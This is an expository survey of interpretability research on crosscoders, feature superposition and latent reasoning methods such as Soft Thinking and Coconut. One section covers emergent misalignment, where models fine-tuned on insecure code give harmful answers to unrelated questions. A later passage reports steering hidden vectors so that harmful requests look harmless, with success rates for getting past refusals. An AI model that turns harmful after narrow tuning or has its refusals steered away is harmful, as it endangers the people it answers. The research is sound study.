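An entry whose base direction has shrunk almost to zero seems to represent something that only the chat model has. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls an entry "chat-only" if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, and shows that the penalty can produce such entries even for concepts that both models have.

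One cause is the same shrinkage that makes sparse autoencoders underestimate values. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and the penalty's weight λ is 0.6. The penalty lowers the best estimate of each strength by λ/2, or 0.3, which leaves 0.7 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The concept then looks new, although the base model represents it too.

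The other cause is that the penalty can be the same for one shared entry as for two separate ones. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder and Dumas, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of a concept that has the same direction in both models but is active in both on some inputs and in only one on others. A good dictionary would have a shared entry for the first kind of input and a separate entry for each model's own uses. But a chat-only entry and a base-only entry can represent the concept on all of these inputs without the shared entry. When the concept is active in both models with value 1 and a direction of length 1, the penalty is 2λ whether the dictionary uses the shared entry or the two separate ones.

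To find these false differences, Minder and colleagues fit a multiple of the entry's chat direction to the base model's hidden vectors, do the same for the chat model's, and divide the first multiple by the second. The ratio should be near 0 if the concept exists only in the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally. They then repeat the test on the crosscoder's reconstructions and on its errors to tell the two causes apart. A concept lost to shrinkage appears in the base model's error, while one that other entries cover appears in the base model's reconstruction.

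Researchers trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. The standard crosscoder found 3,176 chat-only entries, but most failed a test of whether they were really specific to the chat model. The researchers then trained a crosscoder with a BatchTopK rule, which limits the average number of active entries and doesn't penalise the length of their directions. Under this rule, one shared entry uses less of the limit than two separate ones. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only entries passed the test. They include entries for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own emotions, and several kinds of request that the model refuses. About 40% are active mainly on the special tokens that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

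To test whether these entries affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the entries' contributions to the base model's hidden vectors and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the predictions were from those of the unaltered chat model. Near the start of a reply, the half of the top 3,176 entries ranked most specific to the chat model closed 50% of this gap, and the other half closed 6%. All the crosscoder's entries together closed 78% of the gap near the start of a reply but only 59% over whole replies, so the dictionary was missing much of what chat tuning changes.

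Even the improved crosscoder can't show that fine-tuning has created new features because, as Minder and colleagues say, it can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that is now active on different inputs. Galichin and colleagues think the latter happens. Minder and colleagues also looked mainly at chat-only entries, so their study doesn't measure whether fine-tuning changed the overlaps among the features that both models share.

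Crosscoders can miss real differences as well as report false ones. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that entries exclusive to one model tend to respond to several unrelated things. According to Shi and colleagues, these entries are also active about ten times as often as shared ones. This may be because a shared entry reduces the error for both models, so a small dictionary has little room for rare features of a single model.

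The problem is worse when the fine-tuning is narrow. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several methods on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders found an entry that could control the behaviour in four or five of the ten, depending on how many entries could be active. A new version that reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the original and fine-tuned models found such an entry in all ten.

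### Can overlapping features explain emergent misalignment?

Betley and colleagues found that language models fine-tuned on the narrow task of writing insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2026) proposes that this happens because the features for insecure code overlap with harmful ones.

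Their argument starts from the usual weighted sum of feature directions. Suppose training on insecure code moves the hidden vector along the direction of the insecure-code feature, $d_{\text{code}}$, by an amount α. If the model reads another feature *j* along its own direction, that reading changes by

$$\Delta f_j \approx \alpha\,(d_j \cdot d_{\text{code}}).$$

If the insecure-code and harmful features have directions of length 1 and an overlap of 0.2, strengthening the insecure-code feature by 1 raises the reading of the harmful feature by 0.2, even though the training data doesn't require that increase. A feature perpendicular to the insecure-code feature would be unaffected. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that the overlap arises in pretraining because insecure code and offensive language often appear together, for example in informal online forums.

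Researchers fine-tuned five models on secure or insecure code and asked them eight open-ended questions, such as "What is your wish?". GPT-4o then rated whether the answers were coherent and in line with human values. The untuned models gave no misaligned answers. To measure overlap, the researchers selected the 100 dictionary entries most closely associated with each kind of code and the 100 most closely associated with toxic text, and averaged the highest cosine similarities between the groups.

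| Model | Similarity to toxic entries, secure code | Similarity to toxic entries, insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

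In every model, the entries for insecure code were closer to the toxic ones than the entries for secure code were. In Gemma 2 2B, the similarity for secure code was about what random directions would give in a space of that size. Incorrect health, career and legal advice gave the same pattern, with similarities of 0.25 to 0.28 in Gemma 2 2B, compared with about 0.05 for correct advice.

However, the size of the overlap predicts the amount of misalignment poorly. The two rise together across the three Gemma models, but the correlation across all five models is only 0.03. Llama has by far the greatest overlap but gave fewer misaligned answers than three of the others. Gemma 2 2B also gave 56 misaligned answers after fine-tuning on secure code, even though the features of secure code barely overlapped with toxic ones. Five models are too few to settle whether more overlap causes more misalignment.

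Minegishi and colleagues also used overlap to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure examples, removed the half closest to the toxic entries, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell from 87 to 57, while removing a random half left 84. Filtering with a language-model judge gave nearly the same result, 59. The overlap filter should remove mainly insecure examples, since those are closest to the toxic entries, and any other method that removed them might work as well. A better test would compare insecure examples at different distances from the toxic entries.

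The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational. They haven't changed the overlap between two features and checked whether misalignment changes with it. Training might also strengthen harmful features directly because they help the model predict the new data, which would happen even if the features' directions were perpendicular.

The derivation has gaps too. Training changes weights, and the resulting change in the hidden vector may not point along a single feature direction. A higher reading may not change the output, since a ReLU with a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference. The argument also assumes that the model reads and writes a feature along the same direction.

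Even if the account is right, emergent misalignment is not evidence that fine-tuned models have more features than dimensions. The account depends on features overlapping, and two features can overlap even in a layer with enough dimensions to keep them separate, as "cat" and "happy" did in the earlier two-dimensional example.

### The missing comparison

All these studies compare a model before and after fine-tuning. None seems to have trained the same language-model architecture on the same task both from scratch and by fine-tuning, and compared how much the features overlap. That comparison would directly test whether the two kinds of training lead to different amounts of superposition.

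The closest design comes from image recognition. *An analysis of the transfer learning of convolutional neural networks* (2020) compared networks trained from scratch on a collection of artworks with networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the same artworks. The fine-tuned networks stayed close to their pretrained weights and to each other, while those trained from scratch moved much further from their starting points. But the study measured similarity between networks, not how features overlap within a layer. The puzzle-solving language models of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues are another near match, but the tests on them were about reasoning in superposition.

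A good comparison of fine-tuned models with models trained from scratch would need several training runs of each. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) trained pairs of toy networks with 8, 16 or 32 neurons on 64 features. The networks in each pair differed only in their random starting weights, yet they arranged the features they shared so differently that almost no neuron in one had a correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the other. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of a model trained from scratch would therefore mostly show differences caused by the starting weights. The number of recoverable features and the average overlap between them would be better measures.

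Comparing only hidden vectors could underestimate what separately trained networks have in common and overestimate what survives fine-tuning. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) compared pretrained vision models and generally found a closer match when one network's hidden vectors were predicted from the other's dictionary values rather than from the other's hidden vectors. In fine-tuned copies of one model, however, Chopra found that the hidden vectors were more alike than the dictionary values.

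The tools for such a study exist. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) trained crosscoders on pairs of separately developed models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 100 million matched pairs of hidden vectors. Two models with the same architecture should be easier to compare.

Results from toy networks suggest that a fine-tuned model would have more feature superposition than a network trained from scratch on the same narrow task. That would be the opposite of what Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found for reasoning in superposition. The network trained from scratch may need fewer features than it has dimensions, so there is little reason for them to overlap. The fine-tuned model starts with all the features it learned from general text, and it should keep far more than the task requires unless the fine-tuning is long enough to erase most of them.

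## How could one vector carry several lines of reasoning?

To reason in superposition, a model would have to pass more than one candidate to the next step. A single written token can't carry several candidates, but Soft Thinking and Coconut pass a vector instead, which in principle can. Neither method requires a layer to represent more features than it has dimensions.

### Soft Thinking

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, give the model a probability-weighted average of token embeddings as its next input. If token *k* has probability $\pi_k$ and embedding $e_k$, the average is

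$$\tilde e = \sum_k \pi_k\, e_k.$$

Suppose a model is working on the earlier puzzle about Rex the dax, and each invented word is a single token. For the next word, it gives "wug" 60%, "zug" 30% and everything else 10%. Soft Thinking drops the unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. If it keeps two tokens, the next input is ⅔ of the embedding for "wug" plus ⅓ of the embedding for "zug". Zhang and colleagues tried keeping between 5 and 30 tokens, and 10 or 15 worked best. When the end-of-reasoning token is the most probable, the model switches back to ordinary tokens and writes its answer.

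This method needs no training, but it relies on an approximation. The probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is an average over all the tokens the model might pick next. Soft Thinking replaces this average of outcomes with the outcome for an average input:

$$\sum_k \pi_k\, P(y \mid x, e_k) \;\approx\; P\Big(y \,\Big|\, x, \sum_k \pi_k\, e_k\Big).$$

If a model responds linearly to its input, its output for a mixture of tokens equals the weighted average of its outputs for the separate tokens. Suppose continuing from "wug" gives the answer "blicket" 90% of the time, and continuing from "zug" gives it 30% of the time. For a mixture of two-thirds "wug" and one-third "zug", a linear model would give "blicket" 70% of the time. Transformers are far from linear, and one that treated the mixture as plain "wug" would give it 90% of the time. According to *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*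 (2025), models mostly rely on the most probable token in the mixture.

Averaging also loses information about which steps belong together. For example, if two equally likely lines of reasoning are "wug" then "blicket" and "zug" then "fep", Soft Thinking would average "wug" with "zug", then "blicket" with "fep". The lines "wug" then "fep" and "zug" then "blicket" would produce the same two averages, so the model would have to work out the correct pairs again from the facts in the question.

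The model also never saw mixed embeddings in training, and a long series of them can make it repeat itself until it reaches its length limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore end the reasoning once the probabilities have stayed concentrated on very few tokens for a set number of steps. With this rule, Soft Thinking raised the average accuracy of three models on mathematics and science questions by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points over written reasoning, and its correct solutions were 12 to 22% shorter.

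These gains are weak evidence that mixing tokens helps, partly because Zhang and colleagues reported the best of the settings they tried. The stopping rule also seems to matter more than the mixing. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, QwQ-32B scored 76.9% with a written chain of thought, 73.3% with mixed embeddings alone and 83.3% with mixed embeddings and the stopping rule. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the scores were 62.0%, 57.0% and 62.7%, in the same order. Mixing alone lowered accuracy on both benchmarks. The written chains of thought did not use the same stopping rule.

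### Coconut

Soft Thinking converts the last hidden vector into probabilities and then into a mixture of embeddings. Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", skips both conversions and feeds the last hidden vector straight back into the model as its next input (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*).

A model has to be trained to do this. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on QwQ-32B without training it first, the model solved none of the AIME problems and always ran to the length limit. They suggest this is because large models usually have separate weights for their input embeddings and output layer, so a hidden vector doesn't resemble the inputs the model was trained on.

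Hao and colleagues start with a pretrained model and problems that have written solutions. They first fine-tune the model on the full solutions, then replace the written steps with latent thoughts, one step at a time. For the Rex puzzle, the stages would be:

| Stage | What follows the question in training |
|---|---|
| 0 | Rex is a dax. Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a blicket. *Answer:* blicket. |
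| 1 | *(thought)* Every dax is a wug. Every wug is a blicket. *Answer:* blicket. |
| 2 | *(thought) (thought)* Every wug is a blicket. *Answer:* blicket. |
| 3 | *(thought) (thought) (thought)* *Answer:* blicket. |

The training loss covers only the text after the thoughts, so a thought doesn't have to summarise the step it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict that text. Because a thought is a vector and not a discrete choice, gradients can pass back through it, so an error in the answer also adjusts how the model computes the earlier thoughts. Training is slow because the model has to compute the thoughts one after another.

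This procedure allows a thought to represent several candidates but doesn't require it. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues distinguish "forced" superposition, which a method like Soft Thinking builds into the input, from "learned" superposition, which would have to develop during training on a task that rewards exploring several paths at once.

### ProsQA

Hao and colleagues created ProsQA as a task of this kind. The Rex puzzle is a very small example. Its four facts make four arrows (Rex → dax, dax → wug, dax → zug and wug → blicket), and the correct answer is the one you can reach from Rex by following the arrows.

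Real ProsQA problems have an average of 23 nodes and 36 arrows, and the shortest path to the correct answer takes 3.8 steps on average. The wrong answer belongs to a separate family of nodes with its own arrows, so a model can't find the right answer just by checking which of the two names appears in the facts. Random guessing is correct 50% of the time.

Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on about 18,000 of these problems in several ways:

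| Training | Accuracy on ProsQA |
|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the earlier stages | 76.1% |
| Coconut's stages, with identical "pause" tokens in place of the thoughts | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 95.5% |

The model that wrote its reasoning often reached a dead end or invented an arrow that wasn't in the problem. Coconut did far better, but the last two rows show that most of the improvement came from the staged training. A pause token is the same every time, so it can't carry a set of candidates from one step to the next as a latent thought might. Coconut's high accuracy is therefore not evidence that it reasons in superposition.

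Latent thoughts made more difference on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Coconut solved 34.1% of them, compared with 24.1% for the version with pause tokens and 42.9% for a model that wrote out its chain of thought. The latent thoughts evidently carried useful information, but it could have been the intermediate results of a single calculation.

### The evidence for breadth-first search

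Hao and colleagues claim that the thoughts carry out a breadth-first search. Their evidence is what the model predicts after each thought. A breadth-first search checks every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on, whereas a depth-first search follows one path to its end before trying another.

A trained Coconut model can switch back to writing after any number of thoughts, which shows what it would have written next. In one ProsQA problem, four arrows lead from "Alex" to "lempus", "sterpus", "zhorpus" and "grimpus". After one thought, the model gave "lempus" the highest probability, 0.33. After two thoughts, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which follows from "grimpus", on a different branch, so it had not committed to "lempus" after the first thought.

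Across the test problems, the probabilities were also spread over several nodes after the first thought and more concentrated after the second. The model evaluated nodes near the end of a path more accurately than nodes further back. Hao and colleagues conclude that it helps to keep several options open until the search is close enough to an answer to compare them.

This evidence is suggestive, but it has other possible explanations. A probability of 0.33 for "lempus" shows that the model's prediction was still uncertain, but not that the model was following all four branches. The later move to "rorpus" could also come from a model that had computed the answer directly from the question. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues later found evidence of such a shortcut in fine-tuned Coconut models.

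### A transformer built to search in parallel

A transformer can in principle perform a breadth-first search with latent thoughts. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Reasoning by Superposition* by constructing weights for a two-layer transformer that solves graph reachability, the general form of the ProsQA puzzle. The transformer receives a graph, a starting node and two candidate nodes, and must output the only candidate that can be reached from the start by following the arrows.

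Let $R_t$ be the set of nodes that can be reached in at most *t* steps, including the starting node. With the constructed weights, the latent thought after *t* steps is

$$h_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|R_t|}} \sum_{v \in R_t} u_v,$$

where $u_v$ is the embedding of node *v* and $|R_t|$ is the number of nodes in the set. In other words, the thought is the sum of the embeddings of all the nodes reached so far, scaled to length 1. The starting node's embedding serves as $h_0$.

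The input represents each arrow with three tokens: its source, its target and an edge marker. Every hidden vector has separate blocks of dimensions for its main content, for two temporary stores and for its position in the text. The transformer computes each new thought in three steps:

1. In the first layer, attention (the part of a transformer that copies information between positions) copies each arrow's source and target into the two stores of its edge marker. Each edge marker then contains a complete arrow.
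2. In the second layer, attention compares the current thought with the source of every arrow. If the thought contains an arrow's source, the arrow gets an equal share of nearly all the attention, and the layer adds its target to the thought.
3. The second layer's feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, checks how strongly the result contains each node. It sets every weight below a small threshold to 0 and every other weight to 1. Scaling the vector to length 1 then gives the next thought.

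### The search on six nodes

The Rex graph has six nodes if we include "gorple". To make it slightly harder, we can add a misleading fact, that every gorple is a zug. Rex is a zug too, but this doesn't make Rex a gorple. (ProsQA wouldn't include this arrow, because no arrows leave its answer choices, but the construction works for any directed graph.) The thoughts are then:

| Latent thought | Nodes it contains | Weight of each |
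|---|---|---|
| $h_0$ | Rex | 1 |
| $h_1$ | Rex, dax | 0.71 |
| $h_2$ | Rex, dax, wug, zug | 0.50 |
| $h_3$ | Rex, dax, wug, zug, blicket | 0.45 |
| $h_4$ | Rex, dax, wug, zug, blicket | 0.45 |

To get from $h_1$ to $h_2$, the second layer attends to the three arrows that start at Rex or "dax", with about a third of the attention on each. The first layer has scaled the stored nodes down by a factor of √3, so each arrow adds its target with a weight of ⅓ × 1/√3, or 0.19. The weights become 0.71 for Rex, 0.90 for "dax", and 0.19 each for "wug" and "zug".

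Attention is never exactly zero, so the other two arrows also add tiny amounts of their targets. The threshold, which is $1/(4n)$ for $n$ nodes, or about 0.04 here, removes these traces. The four remaining nodes get equal weights, which gives $h_2$.

In the next step, "wug" adds "blicket" to the vector. No arrow leaves "zug", so it stays in the vector but adds nothing. The arrow from "gorple" to "zug" never gets any attention, because "gorple" is never in the vector.

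To answer, the model adds the two candidates to the final thought. Each node gets 1 if it is a candidate and another 1 if the search has reached it, so "blicket" gets 2 and "gorple", which the search has not reached, gets 1. The output layer therefore picks "blicket".

Much of the parallel computation happens in the attention layer, which compares the thought with every arrow at once. The vector records only where the search has been, not the routes it took, so you can't tell from $h_3$ alone that the search reached "blicket" through "wug". The phrase "several lines of reasoning" therefore overstates what the vector contains, although the earlier thoughts and the arrows remain available for reconstructing a route.

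### Step counts and assumptions

The number of thoughts needed depends on the graph's diameter, which is the most steps needed to get from any node to another it can reach. In the example, the diameter is 3. Zhu and colleagues prove that one set of weights gives the right answer for every graph up to a chosen size, as long as the number of thoughts exceeds the diameter. Their summary of the result gives the number of thoughts as the diameter itself. The formula for $h_t$ suggests that this is enough, because $h_3$ already contains "blicket". Extra thoughts do no harm, since the set of nodes stops growing.

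For a graph of *N* nodes, the best known method for a transformer of fixed depth with a written chain of thought takes on the order of *N*² steps. Ignoring constant factors, a graph with 100 nodes and a diameter of 10 would take roughly 10,000 written steps, compared with about 10 latent thoughts. But nobody has proved that written reasoning needs this many steps, and Zhu and colleagues leave the question open. A model that happened to choose correctly at every branch could write down a shortest path in no more steps than the diameter.

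Extra layers can also replace extra thoughts. Zhu and colleagues cite a proof by Merrill and Sabharwal that a transformer can solve reachability if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length. Roughly speaking, each group of layers can double the distance covered, so three doublings would cover eight steps. ProsQA solutions have at most six steps and GPT-2 has 12 layers, so it may be deep enough to solve many of the puzzles without using latent thoughts to search. This would fit its high accuracy with pause tokens.

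The construction assumes that the token embeddings all have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so it has reasoning in superposition but no feature superposition. This assumption requires the layer to have at least one dimension per token in the vocabulary, and three times that with the two temporary stores. For GPT-2's vocabulary, the layer would need more than 150,000 dimensions, while GPT-2 has 768.

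Zhu and colleagues say that almost perpendicular embeddings could take up less space in practice, but this would bring back interference. If GPT-2's token directions were random, each node in a 100-node thought would have a reading of about 0.1. The false readings of other tokens would typically be about 0.036 in size, but with some 50,000 tokens, more than a hundred would exceed 0.1 by chance. A simple threshold would then count unrelated tokens as part of the thought. Checking only the names in the puzzle would avoid most of these errors, because there are far fewer names than tokens.

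Other assumptions make the task easier than ordinary reasoning in text. Every node is a single token, and every arrow has the same three-token format. The feed-forward network uses a hard threshold, while language models normally use continuous functions. The attention has to be sharp enough to ignore irrelevant arrows, which depends on setting a maximum input length in advance.

The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but doesn't show that training finds them. Coconut's training rewards correct predictions of the remaining steps and the answer, and a model can make those predictions without keeping track of every node it could have reached. But when Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer model from scratch, its thoughts resembled those in the construction.

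## Do pretrained and fine-tuned models reason in superposition?

Most evidence suggests that pretrained and fine-tuned models don't reason in superposition. When a model pretrained on text receives a mixture of tokens from Soft Thinking, it behaves almost as if it had received only the most probable token. Models fine-tuned with Coconut solve ProsQA puzzles nearly as well without their latent thoughts as with them. One research group claims that a different kind of fine-tuning does produce reasoning in superposition, but the group's measure can indicate several lines of reasoning when the model is following only one. These findings don't concern feature superposition, which all these models may have.

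### Soft Thinking compared with written reasoning

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested Soft Thinking on QwQ-32B, Qwen2-1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. None of the three had been trained with latent thoughts, although QwQ and the DeepSeek model had learned to write long chains of thought. The problems came from the mathematics datasets MATH500, AIME 2024 and GSM8K.

Each model worked on each problem twice, once with Soft Thinking and once with ordinary tokens. Every 50 steps, the researchers applied the logit lens at five layers and measured the entropy of the resulting token distributions. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, from 0 when one token has all the probability to ln *k* nats when *k* tokens are equally likely. The entropy curves for the two methods were nearly identical, high in the early and middle layers and almost zero at the last. Entropy should have been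 higher under Soft Thinking if the mixtures preserved several candidates.

This is indirect evidence, because the logit lens shows only which tokens a vector makes likely, and the vector may contain other information. A model could represent two ways to solve an equation and still assign nearly all the probability to an equals sign as the next symbol. The two runs may also have approached the problem differently. According to the paper's appendix, the main curves for QwQ-32B come from only five selected problems, although the caption gives 500. The appendix also includes curves for the full sets.

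### Replacing a mixture with its top token

In a second experiment, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues computed the model's next prediction twice every 50 steps of a Soft Thinking run, once with the usual mixture as input and once with the embedding of the most probable token in its place. All earlier inputs stayed the same.

| Average | Qwen2-1.5B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the resulting hidden vectors | 0.998 | 0.996 |
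| Entropy of the mixing weights | 0.10 nats | 0.18 nats |

The predictions hardly differed either. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, which is 0 for identical distributions, was at most about 0.1 for QwQ-32B and about 0.0001 in its middle layers. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it stayed near zero from layer 20 of 80 onward.

However, the mixtures contained very little besides the top token. A mixture of 95.5% one token and 4.5% another would have the same entropy, 0.18 nats. If those two embeddings were perpendicular and equally long, the mixture would have a cosine similarity of 0.999 with the top token before the model processed it. The similarity of 0.996 is therefore weak evidence about what the model does with a real mixture.

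The average probably includes a minority of steps with more even weights. If a quarter of the steps split the weight evenly between two tokens and the rest put all of it on one token, the average would be 0.17 nats. But most of the measurements must have come from steps where Soft Thinking gave the model almost nothing to hold in superposition.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues therefore repeated the tests on the two Qwen-family models with equal weights on the 3, 10 or 15 most probable tokens. These inputs are very different from a single token, as an equal mixture of 15 perpendicular embeddings has a cosine similarity of only 0.26 with each of them. The logit lens readings in the middle layers were still close to those for the top token alone. Equal weights don't show which token was most probable, so the model probably recovered it from the context. This is much better evidence that pretrained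 models reduce a mixture to one token, although the logit lens could miss differences in layers where its readings are spread over many tokens.

The reduction was not complete. On MATH500, QwQ-32B scored as follows:

| Input during reasoning | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 97.1% | 4,326 |
| Weighted mixture of up to 10 tokens | 96.8% | 4,056 |
| Equal mixture of 3 tokens | 94.0% | 5,388 |

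If the model had turned every equal mixture into its top token, the last row should have resembled ordinary decoding. The extra tokens evidently made the reasoning longer and slightly less accurate, which suggests that they disturbed it rather than enabling useful parallel reasoning. Soft Thinking also failed to raise accuracy on AIME 2024, scoring about 76% against 77% for written reasoning.

### Mixtures at real branching points

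Sampling every 50 steps mostly selects steps where the model has only one plausible next token. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* looked more closely at steps where the model had more than one.

The researchers first collected nearly a million reasoning steps from QwQ-32B on two years of AIME problems. For steps with a mixed input, they compared the model's predictions after the mixture with its predictions after the top token alone and after the second token alone. The predictions after the mixture nearly always matched those after the top token and often had almost nothing in common with those after the second.

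They then picked steps where the top two tokens would lead to very different continuations, and mixed the two tokens with weights of 60% and 40%. At every layer, they used the logit lens to list the top ten tokens for the mixture and the top five for each single token. The list of ten could hold both lists of five if the model kept both continuations.

Both continuations did become more visible in the first two or three layers. After that, the overlap with the first token's list rose to 100%, while the overlap with the second token's list fell but didn't reach zero, which the researchers attribute to tokens that appeared on both lists. So the model seems to represent two candidates briefly and drop one before it makes its prediction.

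This experiment avoids the problem of nearly pure mixtures, but the token with the larger weight was also the one the model was already more likely to choose. The result could therefore be due to the weight or to this existing bias. The equal-weight test suggests that the bias alone may be enough to produce it.

If a model always follows the top token, Soft Thinking should perform like greedy decoding, which writes the most probable token at every step. This often works less well than sampling, where the model picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Average scores over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming mostly fit this explanation:

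| Model | Greedy tokens | Sampled tokens | Soft Thinking | Soft Thinking with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 | 79.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 | 83.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 | 83.4 |

For the last column, the researchers added random noise to the token probabilities before mixing the embeddings. This raised the average by 3 to 7 points over plain Soft Thinking. Noise sometimes gives a different token the highest probability, so it can help a model that follows only one line of reasoning. The noisy version also beat ordinary sampling by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Richer inputs might explain that small advantage, but so might tuning, because the researchers chose the noise level after trying several.

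### Coconut without its latent thoughts

Fine-tuning could teach a model to use mixtures that it would otherwise ignore. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-2 on ProsQA with Coconut's staged training. With six latent thoughts, the model answered 99.0% of the puzzles correctly. It still answered 96.6% correctly when it had to answer immediately after the question, even though the answer had always followed written steps or latent thoughts in training.

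Each ProsQA question offers two possible answers, which allowed a second test. The researchers again left out the latent thoughts, but this time they compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two answers. They ran this test on GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models:

| Model | Written chain of thought | Coconut | Coconut without latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 85.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
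| SmolLM2 (135 million) | 72.7% | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2 (360 million) | 85.0% | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| SmolLM2 (1.7 billion) | 98.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The largest drop in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point. GPT-2's accuracy didn't drop at all in this test, so many of its extra errors in the first test may have come from writing something other than whichever of the two answers it ranked higher.

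The GPT-2 results come from a single training run, but the SmolLM2 models make it unlikely that the result was an accident of that run. The paper presents the SmolLM2 models as a replication of the fine-tuned result, so when its appendix says that each had a "fresh random initialization", the phrase probably refers to the random seed, not to training from scratch.

A model might still compute latent thoughts that hold several candidates, even if it doesn't need them. To check, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues used the logit lens to measure how probability was divided among the names in each puzzle at each thought. They sorted the names into four groups: the correct next node, neighbours that lead the wrong way, the final answer, and everything else. In the Rex puzzle, once the search has reached "dax", these would be "wug", "zug", "blicket" and any remaining names, respectively. A breadth-first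 search should favour "wug" and "zug" together, then move on to "blicket".

The fine-tuned model showed no such progression, since the final answer had most of the probability from the first step onward. In the model trained to write its reasoning, the correct next node was the most probable in the early steps, and the final answer became the most probable only at the end. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues conclude that the Coconut model had learned a shortcut, computing the answer while processing the question and then copying it through the latent thoughts.

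The pattern was similar on ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with true-or-false answers. Before the first latent thought, the model already gave about 93% of the probability to the correct label. This fell to about 60% during the latent thoughts and recovered afterwards. If the model had been searching during these thoughts, it should have become more confident as the search progressed.

The fine-tuned GPT-2 answered 17 of 500 ProsQA test puzzles correctly with latent thoughts and incorrectly without them. On these puzzles, the final answer had only about 25 to 35% of the probability, so the thoughts may have helped where the shortcut failed. But about 70% of the probability went to names in the "everything else" group, whereas a breadth-first search should have favoured the correct next node and its neighbours. Even these puzzles are therefore no clear sign of reasoning in superposition.

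These tests cover only the latent thoughts, so they don't rule out a search inside the model's layers. GPT-2 could hold several nodes in one hidden vector while it reads the question, and Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have learned to carry out the steps internally. An earlier version of their paper, *The Illusion of Superposition in Latent CoT via Soft Thinking*, covered only Soft Thinking and fine-tuned Coconut, and concluded that neither uses superposition for reasoning.

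### Giving a model the wrong thoughts

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about larger models by altering the latent thoughts instead of removing them. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ProntoQA, using either written reasoning or Coconut with five latent thoughts.

In one experiment, researchers gave the models harmful requests. They used probes to find how hidden vectors for harmful and harmless requests differed, then shifted the vectors for the harmful requests so that the requests looked harmless. GPT-4o judged whether each model's response had changed as intended.

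| Model | Success when shifting written reasoning | Success when shifting latent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.9% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 11.9% | 9.6% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 11.9% | 0% |

The latent thoughts had much less influence than written reasoning in the two Llama models, but only slightly less in Qwen. Written reasoning usually takes far more than five tokens, so shifting it may also have been a bigger intervention. Whether a model refuses a request has little to do with whether it can follow several branches of a puzzle.

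In a second, more relevant experiment, Zhang, Tang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects, but swapped its reasoning for reasoning it had produced for another question. Accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4% when the reasoning was written, but barely changed when it consisted of latent thoughts (60.9% to 61.0%). If the model had relied on candidate answers held in its latent thoughts, swapping in thoughts from another question should have lowered its accuracy.

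The swap changed 17.9% of the answers, compared with 52.8% for written reasoning, so the thoughts had some effect. Since accuracy stayed the same, the changes must have corrected about as many answers as they spoiled, so the thoughts seem to have acted more like noise than reasoning.

MMLU mainly tests knowledge, so latent thoughts learned on logic puzzles may not have helped much there. Latent thoughts mattered more on GSM8K in the original Coconut experiments, so the tests on ProsQA and MMLU don't show that fine-tuned models always ignore them. But the benefit on GSM8K doesn't require superposition.

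### A claim that fine-tuning does produce superposition

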